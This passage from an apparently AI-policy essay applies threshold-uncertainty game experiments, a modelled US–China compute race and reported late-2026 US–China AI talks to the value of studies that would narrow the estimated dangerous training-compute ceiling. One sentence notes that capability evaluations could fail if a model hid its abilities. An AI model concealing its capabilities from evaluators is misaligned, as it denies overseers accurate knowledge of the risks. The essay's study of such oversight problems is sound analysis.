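But the argument fails if one government can block an increase indefinitely. The low ceiling would then be permanent, and the world would lose most of the study's value. Governments that accept a low ceiling because it is temporary should agree in advance on what evidence would justify raising it.

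### How a known danger point helps rivals cooperate

Better information can also make governments more willing to cooperate, a benefit that the single-agency model leaves out. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied this with a game in which each player decides how much to pay toward preventing a catastrophe. The players do best as a group if they pay enough to be certain of preventing it, but each would rather let the others pay.

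The catastrophe happens if total contributions fall short of a threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere within a known range. Suppose everyone else is contributing their share of the amount that guarantees safety. A player who holds back one unit saves money but makes the catastrophe slightly more likely. If the range is narrow, each missing unit adds a lot to that chance, so self-interest is enough to keep the player contributing. If it is wide, each unit matters little and holding back pays. Contributing in full is therefore in each player's interest only if:

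Width of the range ≤ loss from catastrophe / (cost of a unit − its direct return to the contributor)

The units in the experiment were poker chips, and each player could buy ten at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip that anyone contributed paid €0.05 to each player, and each player lost €15 if the group missed the threshold. The dividing line is therefore a range of 15 / (1 − 0.05), or 15.8 chips. Holding back one expensive chip saves a player €0.95. It adds €1.50 to the player's expected loss when the range is 10 chips, but only €0.75 when the range is 20.

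The players were 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student announced a non-binding pledge and then chose an actual contribution. A computerized wheel then picked the threshold. The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version of the game, and only its range changed.

| Threshold (chips) | Width of the range | Result in ten groups | Players who kept their pledge |
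|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 avoided the catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 1 reduced the chance of it by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 to 20, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't guarantee success even when the range is narrow enough, because contributing is pointless if nobody else does. Players also need to trust each other, and they kept their pledges much more often when the range was narrow. Barrett and Dannenberg report that their 2012 experiment found a similar collapse when the location of the threshold was uncertain, but no effect from uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be.

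If the theory is right, a small improvement in knowledge may do nothing for cooperation. Narrowing the range from 30 chips to 20 would still leave players too uncertain to cooperate, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 could change their behavior completely.

Climate researchers hope that early-warning signals, such as signs that an ice sheet is becoming less stable, could narrow the range of possible thresholds in time to act. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) explains that the Paris Agreement relies on fear of a dangerous threshold to bring countries together. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) examines how such signals affect cooperation when the threshold is uncertain. The danger point for compute also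 shifts, because methods keep improving. A warning about today's danger point could therefore soon leave governments as uncertain as before.

Barrett and Dannenberg caution that an early warning may never come, may be wrong, or may come too late for anyone to act. Capability evaluations could fail in the same ways if a model hid its abilities or became dangerous during training.

### Would this work for the United States and China?

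Suppose the running example involved two rival states with no enforceable treaty. Each would suffer half of the 100-unit loss if either crossed the danger point, and each could gain 5 units, mostly at its rival's expense, by getting one order of magnitude ahead. Each would then keep training larger models until another order of magnitude would add 5 units to its own expected loss. The table shows where they would stop, at best, if the central estimate stays at 10^29.

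| Standard deviation | Where rivals stop (FLOP) | Chance of crossing the danger point | Net value to both | Net value with a single agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10^26.90 | 8.1% | 18.8 | 24.6 |
| 1.0 | 10^27.34 | 4.8% | 22.5 | 26.0 |
| 0.5 | 10^27.98 | 2.1% | 25.9 | 27.4 |

The study that reduces the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.0 would be worth about 3.7 units here, nearly three times its value to a single agency. Most of that value comes from preventing disasters, because the rivals start out taking much larger risks. The sudden change seen in the experiment does not occur here, because a bell curve has no lower edge at which both states would naturally stop.

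Verification and penalties can partly substitute for better information. At the single agency's best ceiling of 10^25.16, a state that cheated by a small amount would gain 5 units per order of magnitude and add only 0.5 to its own expected loss. An expected penalty of 4.5 units per order of magnitude would deter it. If inspectors caught 90% of cheats, the penalty for those caught would have to be 5 units per order of magnitude. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that countries need enforcement when the threshold is very uncertain, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a successful example.

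With reliable enforcement, the study's value falls back to about 1.3 units, because governments would comply even without fear of the danger point. Better information therefore helps cooperation most when enforcement is weak or governments haven't yet agreed to a treaty. The MIRI draft provides for strong enforcement, including inspections on 24 hours' notice and, as a last resort, military strikes. But the council must agree to each inspection, and a government suspected of cheating could refuse.

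Two states should find it easier to cooperate than ten anonymous students who play for real only once. They can watch each other, negotiate repeatedly and retaliate. On the other hand, the students all knew the range and the size of the loss, while governments disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good," though he also said it needs careful watching. ("SI," for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI.)

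A narrower estimate can deter a government only if that government believes it. If an American study found that AI becomes dangerous at a low level of training compute, China might dismiss it as an attempt to hold China back, and the United States might do the same with a Chinese study. A study that both governments helped design and run would therefore do more for cooperation than an equally accurate study by one of them.

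### US–China talks in late 2026

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks, but not a ceiling. At a September meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese government to AI. The governments planned another exchange by the end of November.

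Before that month's summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods is the part of the dialogue most relevant to a ceiling, because the two governments would be more likely to believe each other's results if they used the same tests.

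The incident channel could carry early warnings, but its rules are unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments hadn't said who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert. A dangerous test result might not count as an incident if nobody had been harmed. The article also quotes Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, who suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could slow even these.

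The Shenzhen agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions is also vague. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The United States has meanwhile tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including access through data centers in other countries. As of early December, there appears to be no public account of the exchange on AI that was due by the end of November.

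Military talks between the United States and China show that agreement can be slow even on a narrower subject. In November, the two armed forces discussed crisis communication and how to avoid unsafe encounters. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

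Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt their full agreement soon. They propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and steps to build trust. Shared tests and an incident channel would fit that first stage, if the governments put them into practice. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
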